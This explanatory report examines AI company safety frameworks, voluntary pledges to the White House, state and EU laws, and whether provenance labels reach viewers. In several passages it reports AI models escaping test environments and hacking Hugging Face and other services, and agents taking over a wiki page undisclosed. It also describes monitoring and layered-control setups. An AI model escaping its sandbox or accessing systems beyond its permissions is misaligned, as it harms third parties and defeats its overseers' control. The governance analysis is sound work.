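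Meta promises in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* to take specified measures if a model reaches its critical risk threshold and "cannot be mitigated". This trigger depends on how dangerous Meta's own model is. But an expert reviewer for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) saw a weakness shared by all the developers' frameworks: "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices".

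### How outside experts grade the companies

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. For its summer 2026 index, seven experts graded nine companies, using 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+.

| Company | Overall score, out of 4.3 | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B− |
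| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | C− |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− |
| xAI | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F |

The top four companies and xAI had published frameworks, but the index found that all of the top four had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined frameworks across the industry. Williams and Freund had feared that other companies would use Anthropic's retreat as an excuse, but the index doesn't establish that it caused the others to retreat. OpenAI had added its clause about rivals ten months before Anthropic released version 3.0.

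Reviewers also found that companies rarely set numerical thresholds, so outsiders cannot easily tell when a company has crossed a line. OpenAI's leadership can overrule its internal safety advisory group. It is unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement. Almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI told the institute that outside testers had finished their work only after OpenAI staff had been using the model widely for some time.

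These grades are informed opinions about what companies disclose, and they don't measure harm. The institute relied mostly on public documents and survey answers from the companies, and could not verify what the companies said. Reviewers graded only the areas they knew and decided for themselves how much each indicator mattered. The overall score gives six areas equal weight, so Anthropic's B+ for openness counts as much as its D+ for preparation for catastrophic risks.

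The institute's own priorities also affect the results. The indicators include whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

Anthropic received the same overall grade as in the previous edition, which predated its decision to drop its promise to pause. Improvements elsewhere may have offset the change, but a company that cares about its grade would learn that it can weaken a central promise and remain in first place.

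### Has a framework ever slowed a company down?

A sceptic might predict from this that safety frameworks produce cheap safeguards but don't hold when a safeguard would put a company behind its competitors. Anthropic's record mostly fits that prediction. It kept filters it could afford and gave up the commitments that might have stopped it for years from building more capable models.

But cost may not be the only reason. The commitments Anthropic gave up were also the hardest to measure and the least useful for one company to keep alone. Anthropic says it could have defined the higher safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but decided that this would undermine the policy's purpose. A company concerned only with appearances might have preferred that option, because it would have technically kept its promise. Anthropic rewrote the policy before it had declared any model past the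 higher thresholds, so we can't observe whether it would have paused.

OpenAI is a partial counterexample. In July 2026 its models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services. Separately, early evidence suggested that Astra, an unreleased OpenAI model, might have crossed the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks in the company's safety framework. In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold while it did smaller tests.

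OpenAI's two-week training pause was the first time it had paused any development over safety concerns, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI's framework had committed it to a pause at the Critical threshold, and it acted on preliminary evidence instead of waiting for proof. It also introduced closer monitoring, which uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. If the monitoring system flags a possible serious breach, OpenAI expects staff to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

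The sceptic's prediction is therefore too strong if it means frameworks never slow a company down. But two weeks is much shorter than the pause Anthropic feared, and OpenAI kept working on its commercial products. Some work stopped for longer, and in mid-August OpenAI was still holding back many training and testing jobs for Astra until they met its new security requirements.

OpenAI also had its own reasons to slow down. Models that can break into other companies' systems could expose OpenAI to lawsuits and might attack its own network. OpenAI would bear a larger share of this harm than it would for most kinds of misuse, so the pause is weak evidence that it would accept a similar delay to protect only people outside the company.

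The pause came after the models had attacked other companies during testing. A framework that concentrates on safeguards before release can miss such harm, and OpenAI acknowledged that it needed to go beyond its existing approach. The public also had to rely on OpenAI's account of its own failures. In September, Fortune (2026) reported on evidence that another group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page and that the company had not disclosed it.

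Companies have begun to speak more favourably about slowing down together. By July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed having the option to slow or pause development of the most advanced models, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. After OpenAI's own pause, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for tools to coordinate the pace of development across companies and countries.

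These statements commit no company to act first. The Future of Life Institute notes that the proposed pauses would start only if several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, agreed to stop at the same time on identical, verifiable terms. The companies have not specified what would trigger or end a pause, or who would decide. In the institute's summary of the results, David Krueger, one of the index's reviewers, welcomed the companies' interest but said that they were still not telling people how urgent the risk is.

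## Do joint pledges change what AI companies do, or only delay law?

A company that worries about falling behind may accept a costly safeguard if its rivals accept it too. Joint pledges are one way to arrange this, and they can also reassure politicians who might otherwise pass a law. The White House has obtained several pledges from AI companies since 2023, and researchers have examined what the companies did after the first.

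### What companies did after the 2023 commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden administration. They promised to test their models for dangers, share information about risks, protect their model weights and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They also promised to find ways to mark AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on their models, study risks to society, and support the use of AI on problems such as cancer and climate change. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024.

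The July version applied only to models more powerful than any already released, so a company that never built one had promised very little. The September version covered models more powerful than the signing company's own best model. The White House set up no way to check whether companies kept their promises.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to check whether the 16 companies had kept their commitments, using evidence that each company had itself published by the end of 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

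OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. The average was about 53%. Results for individual promises varied far more.

| Promise | Companies with public evidence of keeping it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 16 |
| Report what its models should not be used for | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
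| Test for every type of risk named in the commitments | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect threats from insiders | 1 |
| Support efforts to help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Every company reported what its models could do, but Wang and colleagues point out that the market already rewards this. To sell a model, a company has to tell customers what the model does, so the pledge probably added little to this reporting.

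Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%, and 11 of them scored zero. A company that scored zero may still have guarded its models but kept the details private so as not to help thieves. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a low score on the others may reflect a lack of disclosure. Some of the 11 also built few models of their own, and Meta was giving away the weights of its main ones. Still, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each scored 67% on this commitment, which suggests that the others could have disclosed more without endangering their security.

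A high score can mislead too. The half of the companies that made no audio or image models all got the full score for the promise to mark AI-made media. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step because the White House had never defined what protecting children would involve.

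The study also can't show how much the pledge changed companies' conduct, because it has no scores from before July 2023 and none for companies that never signed. Suppose one company scored 80% and would have scored 75% without the pledge, while another scored 35% and would have scored 15%. The pledge would have had four times as much effect on the second company, even though its score is less than half as high.

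The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged less than 45%. Early joiners also did better than late ones among the electric utilities in the Climate Challenge programme. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the promises better, which would make this another case of self-selection.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI, averaged 74%, compared with about 40% for the other companies. The forum publishes technical reports partly to help companies keep such commitments, so it may have improved its members' conduct. But its members are among the industry's largest and most closely watched companies, and might have scored well without it.

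Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a pledge, explaining what they did to fulfil each promise and whether they would have done it anyway. Companies have an interest in exaggerating how much the pledge influenced them, but they would at least have to point to something they changed.

Scoring the companies again would also be informative, because President Trump repealed Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, just after the period the study covers, while the companies' pledges remained in place. If companies had made their pledges mainly to prevent regulation, their scores should have fallen once regulation became less likely.

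### The September 2026 accord

By September 2026 the companies were under much more pressure. Three of them had disclosed incidents in which their models reached systems outside their test environments. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a dire warning, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all said AI development needed to slow down. Their proposals depended on the companies acting together and, to some extent, on regulation.

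On 29 September, Trump and representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page accord at the White House. Some reports call it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, and others call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, because that day Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that companies should set up when they train and deploy the most advanced models.

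| Layer | Task |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including cyber, biological and chemical risks; ensure that models do not hack or access other systems in unintended ways |
| Internal checking team | Check that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems |
| Independent outside auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls are working |
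| Independent committee of the board | Receive reports from everyone above and ensure that the company fixes any problems |

Four layers can catch much more than one if they work independently. Suppose a company's controls miss 10% of the dangerous things its models do, and each of the other three layers catches half of what the earlier layers missed. Only 1.25% would then go unnoticed. But if all four layers rely on the same test, and that test can't detect a certain kind of behaviour, the extra layers will miss it too and the figure stays at 10%. The auditor therefore adds most by running its own tests instead of reviewing the company's.

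The last layer matters because executives can ignore their own staff. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI had ignored employees' security concerns months before its models hacked Hugging Face. Executives had reportedly pressed for faster testing. An independent board committee could give such employees someone else to turn to, if its members understand the warnings and are willing to delay a product.

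The accord has no announced means of enforcement. Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) notes that it names no auditors and is not legally binding. Trump called it "morally binding". Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that when a reporter asked him why tech leaders should be trusted to regulate themselves, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people".

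The four points include no call for companies to slow down, although several signatories had made one only weeks before. Amazon and Microsoft, which signed the 2023 commitments, are not among the six signatories, though Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House lunch.

Supporters mostly defend the accord as a first step. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters that it "isn't the only thing we will ever do". The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which could make the four points more specific. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the framework "in many ways a positive step" but adds that it leaves other questions about governing advanced AI unanswered. Thom Tillis, a Republican senator, suggested that companies might develop their own rules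 along with some kind of certification, perhaps like the international standards for quality management. ISO 14001, which applies the same approach to the environment, has had modest measured benefits.

Critics think the companies' incentives are too strong for a promise to overcome. Duball quotes Alex Pascal, who directs a research centre on the internet and society at Harvard, as saying that only liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. He argues that the harm from the companies' unsafe decisions falls on the public. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

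The accord is at least public, so outsiders can read what the companies promised and try to hold them to it. In August many of the same companies had agreed with the government on an earlier voluntary framework, but *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that officials did not publish it.

Five days after the signing, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). If this group demanded to see the companies' audits, the accord would have the monitoring that the 2023 commitments lacked.

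The Dumfries House Principles, another joint pledge, date only from December 2026, so nobody has had time to measure their effect. Researchers could score the companies' conduct now, which would give them the baseline they lacked in 2023, and score it again in a year.

### Did the accord stop a law?

On the day of the signing, Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 through a procedure that any one senator can block by objecting. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected.

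The bill would have gone much further than the accord. According to Roll Call, it would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with the power to set enforceable technical standards. Developers of the most advanced models would have had to give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release. They would also have had to report safety incidents within 30 days, or 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

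The accord probably did not defeat this bill. Cruz objected to the bill before the White House had released the accord's text, and he gave other reasons. He thought the bill gave too much power to the board and the Commerce Department, and he wanted a role for independent judges. He also wanted any federal standard to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws. His own talks with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, on a safety bill had already stalled, Everett and Gold (2026) reported that morning in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. The order of events isn't conclusive, since Republicans may have known what the companies were about to sign, but Trump had been resisting new AI safety rules for some time.

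Better evidence that pledges displace legislation comes from the House of Representatives. After the White House lunch, Speaker Mike Johnson praised the industry's "statement of principles" and its layers of internal and external review. He promised that lawmakers would keep deliberating but did not commit to any legislation. The accord gave him something to cite, though he might have said much the same without it.

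Other politicians were not reassured. Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator who co-sponsored Warner's bill, asked whether anyone could trust self-regulation by companies "rolling toward the biggest IPOs in human history". Josh Hawley, a Republican, published an article that day in favour of compulsory testing before release. Two weeks earlier, he and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had been pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Warner told reporters two days after the signing that he would keep pushing his bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

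These reactions differ from the results of the experiments described earlier, in which modest voluntary programmes dissuaded voters, activists and officials from seeking stricter rules. But the senators who spoke out were already committed to legislation. The experiments are more relevant to people who were still undecided, and nobody has measured how the accord affected them.

If a federal law was unlikely anyway, the public lost little from any delay the accord caused. When pledges are weighed against the law they may forestall, a weak threat of law makes almost any real improvement worth accepting. A weak threat also makes companies unwilling to offer much, and the accord does not require them to give up any product or meet any deadline that the White House has announced.

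We can't tell from the timing of joint pledges whether they change what AI companies do or only delay law. The 2023 commitments and the 2026 accord both came when the public and legislators were worried about AI. Companies trying to forestall a law would likely have made pledges then, but so would companies responding to the same dangers that worried everyone else.

### What the companies asked legislators for

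Lobbying gives a clearer idea of what companies want. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to have safety plans and yearly independent audits. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. After amendments, Anthropic concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, and Elon Musk, who owns xAI, supported it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. Two years later, all five companies signed an accord that included independent audits.

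Three companies opposed a bill that would have made audits compulsory, then promised to conduct audits voluntarily. A company can reasonably object to a bill that contains a good idea, but voluntary audits leave each company free to choose their scope and timing, and whether to continue them.

OpenAI has also asked a government to accept voluntary commitments in place of legal duties. In August 2025, while California was considering a successor to SB 1047, the company wrote to Newsom suggesting that the state treat developers as complying with its rules if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The proposal would have let a company satisfy a state law through agreements that the state did not write and could not enforce, though a company could argue for this just to avoid duplicate paperwork.

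Federal politicians have tried to remove state AI rules. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI in a budget bill, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. That December Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Several large technology companies have supported a single national standard. A strict standard could benefit the public by replacing weak state laws, but one with few requirements would leave the public relying mainly on the companies' pledges.

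People in the industry have also spent heavily on elections. Greg Brockman, who signed the accord for OpenAI, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that launched in 2025 with more than $100 million. The group opposes what it regards as excessive AI regulation and chose Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's AI safety bill, as its first target. Anthropic gave $20 million in 2026 to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Signatories of the same pledge can therefore want very different laws, and legislators can learn little about a company's position from its signature.

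Some companies now present pledges as a step toward legislation. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework*, published in June 2026, includes the companies' voluntary commitments to the White House among the "building blocks" of a federal safety framework. The timing suggests OpenAI wanted to influence a debate that had already begun. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that the proposal came a day after a White House executive order on advanced AI and in the same week that OpenAI's chief executive met congressional leaders. Two House members, one from each party, had also drafted an AI bill.

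Anthropic went further in October and drafted a bill. It would let the Commerce Department ask a judge to block the release of a model that posed an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*. Cruz had asked for a similar role for a judge three weeks earlier. Neely credits Anthropic with proposing a test that a court could enforce, but warns that companies tend to propose standards they can meet. The government might find it very difficult to prove an "imminent" risk before anyone had used the model.

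### How voluntary practices became law

Voluntary practices have helped shape three sets of binding rules. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies promised to publish frontier safety frameworks, which a few, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had already done. Governments then began to require such frameworks from companies that had not volunteered.

California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report dangers. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

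New York's RAISE Act, signed three months later, is similar but generally gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. The 15-day and 72-hour limits are both shorter than the 30 days Warner's bill would normally have allowed. A federal law modelled on his bill could therefore weaken reporting requirements if it overrode the state laws, although it could be stricter than they are about access to models before release.

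The European Union's AI Act instead sets legal duties for the developers of general-purpose models, and a code of practice published in July 2025 describes one way to fulfil them. Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but the duties apply either way. Under the code's safety chapter, developers of the most advanced models commit to writing a safety framework, assessing their models' risks and reporting serious incidents. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the Act and created legal uncertainty.

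In Europe, Meta turned down a code that a regulator would use to judge its conduct. A year later, in Washington, it signed the 2026 accord, which no regulator enforces. These decisions suggest that the accord was a much smaller commitment, although Meta's views on safety may also have changed in the meantime, especially after its own testing incident.

These laws support the view that pledges can make later regulation easier. Companies worked out what a framework might contain, legislators could see that requiring one was practical, and companies that already had frameworks had less reason to oppose the laws. Similarly, laws eventually covered three quarters of what the chemical industry's Responsible Care program had originally asked for.

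But the earlier promises also limited what the laws required. SB 53 lets each company decide in its own framework how dangerous a model must be before the company has to hold it back, and then requires the company to follow that framework. For a company that already did so, the law's main immediate benefit is to make quiet neglect riskier. Punishing companies for breaking their own promises also gives them a reason to promise less.

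The penalty may be too small to prevent this kind of neglect. SB 53's strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of their yearly revenue. If a company would lose $100 million in sales by delaying a product for a month to follow its framework, it would save money by paying the fine. The rest of the deterrent would have to come from bad publicity and further lawsuits.

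A law's effect depends heavily on how officials apply it. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argues that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. For example, if the state accepted vague frameworks, companies would learn that they could comply without changing much.

### Would the accord's design have worked in older industries?

Outside checks, penalties, clear results and a credible threat of law each appeared in at least some of the older programmes that seemed to work, but the evidence can't show which mattered most. The table compares what the AI pledges and laws contain.

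| | Outside check | Penalty | Who decides what is safe enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 commitments | None on whether companies kept them | None | Each company |
| 2026 accord | Independent auditor or evaluator | None announced | Mostly each company |
| SB 53 | Incident reports to the state, but no compulsory audit | Up to $1 million per violation | Each company, in its framework |
| EU code of practice | Regulator, and outside evaluators in many cases | Fines under the AI Act | Each company, subject to the regulator |
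| Warner's bill (blocked) | Government access before release | Enforceable standards | AI Safety Board |

The accord's audit is its main improvement on the 2023 commitments. It could also achieve more than Responsible Care's audits of management systems, because the auditor must assess whether the controls work. But if each company chooses and pays its own auditor, that arrangement will encourage the leniency seen in Gujarat. The signatories could reduce this problem by paying into a common fund and letting someone else assign the auditors.

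Most of the accord's rules are input standards. The exception is the rule that models should not hack or access other systems in unintended ways. This rule sets a result, which outsiders can sometimes verify because the victims may notice. Companies also already pay for some of this kind of harm. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack. For biological and chemical risks, where companies probably bear a much smaller share of the harm, the accord calls only for monitoring.

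The only penalty for breaking the accord is embarrassment. The nuclear industry's INPO adds to that pressure by giving grades that affect insurance premiums, and the AI companies could build something similar. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body to test advanced models before release. The idea came from an essay by Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who compared the body to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers police one another. That authority can fine its members and expel them from the industry, and a federal agency supervises it.

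The federal government posed little legal threat to AI companies in the autumn of 2026, though state laws and lawsuits posed more. On the Future of Life Institute's index, xAI scored far below the other AI developers that signed the accord. It had the most room to improve, so the accord could change its conduct more than theirs. But Short and Toffel found that companies with poor records are less likely to police themselves, so xAI may also be the least likely to follow through.

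The accord looks more like Responsible Care after 2005 than like INPO. It adds an outside audit to a system in which companies set most of their own standards and face no real penalty for missing them.

A signatory could make its promise more credible without waiting for Congress by writing the accord's independent audit into its own framework. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so California could seek a fine if the company skipped the audit. The company could still remove the audit from a later version, but it would have to publish and explain the change. If Congress overrode SB 53 without an equivalent rule, companies would lose this way of binding themselves.

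## Do provenance labels reach the people who see AI-made content?

In 2023 the leading AI companies promised the White House they would find ways to mark AI-made audio and images. This promise is easier for outsiders to check than most, because anyone can make a picture with an AI tool, post it online and see whether a label appears. To mark content, companies mainly either attach a signed record to the file or hide a signal in the picture or sound itself.

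### Signed records

Provenance data describes how, when and with what tool someone made a media file. The main industry standard for it is Content Credentials, written by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The coalition formed in 2021, before realistic AI images were common. Its steering committee includes Adobe, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news media, explains the system in a guide for publishers (IPTC, 2026).

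Suppose someone asks an AI tool for a video of a flood. The tool writes a record, known as a manifest, which names the tool and states that AI made the video. It also calculates a hash, a number that depends on every part of the file. A toy hash for a picture of four pixels could multiply the first pixel's brightness by 1, the second's by 2, the third's by 3 and the fourth's by 4, then add the results and keep the last two digits. If the brightness values are 12, 40, 7 and 31, the total is 237 and the hash is 37. If someone brightens the third pixel from 7 to 8, the hash becomes 40. Real hashes are much longer, so in practice nobody can alter a file without changing its hash.

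The tool adds the hash to the manifest and signs it with a private key, a secret number that the tool's maker controls. Anyone can use the matching public key to check the signature, but not to forge one.

The viewer's software recalculates the hash from the file it received. If the result is different, someone has changed the file since the tool signed it. The software also checks the signature and looks for the tool's certificate on a list of products that have met C2PA's security requirements.

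The tool signs the manifest, so the signature doesn't identify the person who used the tool. A publisher that wants to attach its name to a file adds a separate signed statement, and IPTC keeps a list of verified news publishers that software can use to check these statements.

Valid credentials don't show that a picture is truthful, since a camera can attach them to a photo of a staged scene. The software that checks credentials also doesn't examine the picture for signs of AI, so it can't identify an AI-made picture that has no credentials.

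### Watermarks

Many programs remove a signed record when they shrink or convert a file. A watermark can survive these changes because it is part of the content. Google's SynthID, for example, alters an image in ways that people can't see but Google's detector can find.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that a secret key selects 10,000 pairs of pixels and specifies which pixel in each pair should be slightly brighter. In an ordinary photograph, about 5,000 pairs will match the key by chance, rarely more than 150 above or below that. If an AI tool adjusts the pixels so that 6,000 pairs match, chance can't plausibly explain it. Compression might damage the pattern and reduce the matches to 5,200, but only about one in 32,000 ordinary photographs would match that well.

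If a platform checked a billion ordinary photographs and flagged every one with at least 5,200 matches, it would wrongly flag about 32,000. A stricter cut-off would reduce the number of false flags but miss more damaged watermarks. IPTC warns that all current watermarking methods produce both false flags and missed watermarks.

Google applies both Content Credentials and SynthID watermarks to images from its Gemini model, and OpenAI has announced that it will use both. If an image loses its credentials, a watermark can help software recover them from a copy the company has stored online, but databases of these copies cost money to run. Companies keep most watermarking methods secret because publishing them would make the marks easier to remove. As a result, software may have to consult a different detector for each company's watermark.

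### From the generator to the phone

An AI-made video passes through at least five stages before someone watches it on a phone, and it can lose its provenance information at any of them.

| Stage | How the information can get lost |
|---|---|
| The AI tool makes the video | Some tools add neither credentials nor a watermark |
| The user edits or forwards it | Other apps may remove the credentials |
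| The platform reads the uploaded file | It may look for a different kind of tag |
| The platform publishes its own copy | It may strip the credentials, or use them internally without showing a label |
| The viewer watches the video | The label may be in a description that the viewer has to open |

If each of five stages preserved the provenance information 80% of the time, independently of the others, only 33% of viewers would see it. Anyone who downloads the platform's copy and posts it elsewhere may be posting a file that has no credentials.

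In October 2025, Washington Post reporters posted a video made with Sora, OpenAI's video app, on eight large platforms using the default settings (*We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps*, 2025). They had first confirmed that the file had Content Credentials, which named OpenAI and stated that AI had made the video. All eight platforms stripped the credentials. Only YouTube disclosed that the video might not be real, and viewers had to open the description to see the words "Altered or synthetic content". A test of one video can't show how often labels fail.

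Even a visible label may go unread. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) reports that Instagram displayed its "AI info" label more than a trillion times over 29 days in October 2024. People clicked on the label or took some other action about 60 million times, roughly 6 for every 100,000 displays. People can read a label without clicking on it, but the number of displays doesn't show that anyone noticed it.

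### What two audits found

Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, has done two larger tests. For the first, published in October 2025, it posted 516 AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, labelling 55%. TikTok labelled content from its own AI tool but no other AI videos, while Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own tools. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings.

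For the second audit, in March 2026, Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the same five platforms. Google had begun to add Content Credentials more consistently, and every platform except Instagram labelled a larger share than in the first audit.

| Platform | Share labelled in March 2026 | Which companies' content it recognised |
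|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | All from Google and OpenAI, none from Meta |
| Pinterest | 67% | OpenAI's and Meta's, but not Google's |
| YouTube | About 50% | All from OpenAI, none from Meta |
| TikTok | About a third | None from Meta |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | Some from Meta |

The last column draws on IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, which traces many of the failures to incompatible tags. Google and OpenAI declare AI use in Content Credentials but follow different versions of the standard. Meta puts the same declaration in ordinary photo metadata. LinkedIn checks only Content Credentials, and Instagram seems to check only photo metadata. Pinterest checks both but can't interpret Google's more complex version. If each company's tools supplied a third of the test posts, these gaps alone would explain why LinkedIn and Pinterest both scored 67%.

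AI companies could fix much of this by including both kinds of tag, as IPTC recommends. IPTC's managing director, Brendan Quinn, told Indicator that the platforms have the talent to adopt Content Credentials "tomorrow" and lack only the will.

Indicator's tests were fairly easy, because the second audit used only well-known tools from companies that had promised to help identify AI-made content. Someone who wants to deceive people can choose a tool that adds no marks. The audits also can't measure how often platforms wrongly label genuine photographs, since Indicator posted only AI-made content. Part of the improvement between the audits may come from differences in the test material.

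### Why companies join the standard but rarely display it

C2PA has more than 400 members besides those on its steering committee, but membership doesn't guarantee that a company uses the standard. Google, Meta and Microsoft were all on the committee when their platforms stripped the credentials from the Sora video. In March 2026, Meta still did not seem to be adding Content Credentials to images from its own AI website. In terms of club theory, these companies could benefit from the programme's reputation without taking on the main burden of earning it.

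Camera and software makers have the clearest commercial reason to add credentials, because they can sell them as a feature. Canon offers a system for news organisations, and Leica, Nikon and Sony include credentials in some professional models. In 2019 Adobe, which sells Photoshop, founded a group to promote provenance technology. Photographers and artists can use credentials to claim credit for their work, which gives them a reason to pay for the software.

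An invisible mark helps AI companies show regulators that they take deception seriously, and it doesn't annoy customers, who are more likely to object to a visible one. OpenAI put a logo on Sora's clips, but subscribers to its Pro plan could download some videos without it. A version of Sora for software developers added neither the logo nor Content Credentials.

Publishers pay to sign their own work. IPTC estimates that a certificate costs hundreds to low thousands of dollars or euros a year, and expects fitting the system into newsroom software to be most of the expense. France Télévisions already signs its daily news broadcasts. Signing helps a publisher prove that a report is its own and that nobody has altered it, but few people will see this information unless platforms display it.

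Platforms control whether most viewers see a label, but they have less to gain from showing one. They pay for the engineering and for handling appeals, and they risk upsetting the people who supply their content. In 2024, Meta's "Made with AI" label angered photographers because minor Photoshop edits could trigger it. PetaPixel's *Instagram Changes 'Made with AI' Label to 'AI Info' After Widespread Backlash* (2024) reports that Meta then changed the wording. Meta and Google also offer their own AI tools, so they have another reason not to make AI content look suspect.

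IPTC argues that platforms benefit from provenance credentials, which let them label content automatically, help moderators judge where it came from and give people a reason to trust the platform. But a platform can get some of these benefits without showing viewers anything. Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on content authenticity, told Indicator that many platforms read the credentials but sometimes use them only internally.

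Suppose a platform saves more on moderation by reading provenance credentials than it spends reading them, but would lose more through complaints and lost posts by displaying labels than it would gain in goodwill. The platform will read the credentials and hide them, even if viewers would benefit from the labels far more than the platform would lose. Shoppers who care about an eco-label can choose the labelled product, but people on social media can't easily tell which platform hides the least provenance information.

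Each company's effort is also less useful if the others do nothing. A platform gains little by reading credentials if few files contain them, and the credentials a camera adds do little for its owner if platforms strip them.

### How viewers respond to labels

Labels can inform people when they do appear. Arosha Bandara of the Open University and Dilrukshi Gamage of the University of Colombo found that labelling content as AI-generated was an effective way to tell people it was fake, according to the Washington Post. Other experiments have found that labels can also make people doubt accurate content.

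In 2024 Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi published two experiments on news headlines with 4,976 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. The effect was a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. Participants seemed to assume that AI had written the labelled headlines without any human supervision, so a clearer label might do less damage to accurate content.

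A label may also fail to undo the effect of a convincing fake. Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky showed people deepfake videos of someone confessing to wrongdoing. The confession still influenced how some participants judged the person's guilt, even though they had received a warning and believed it.

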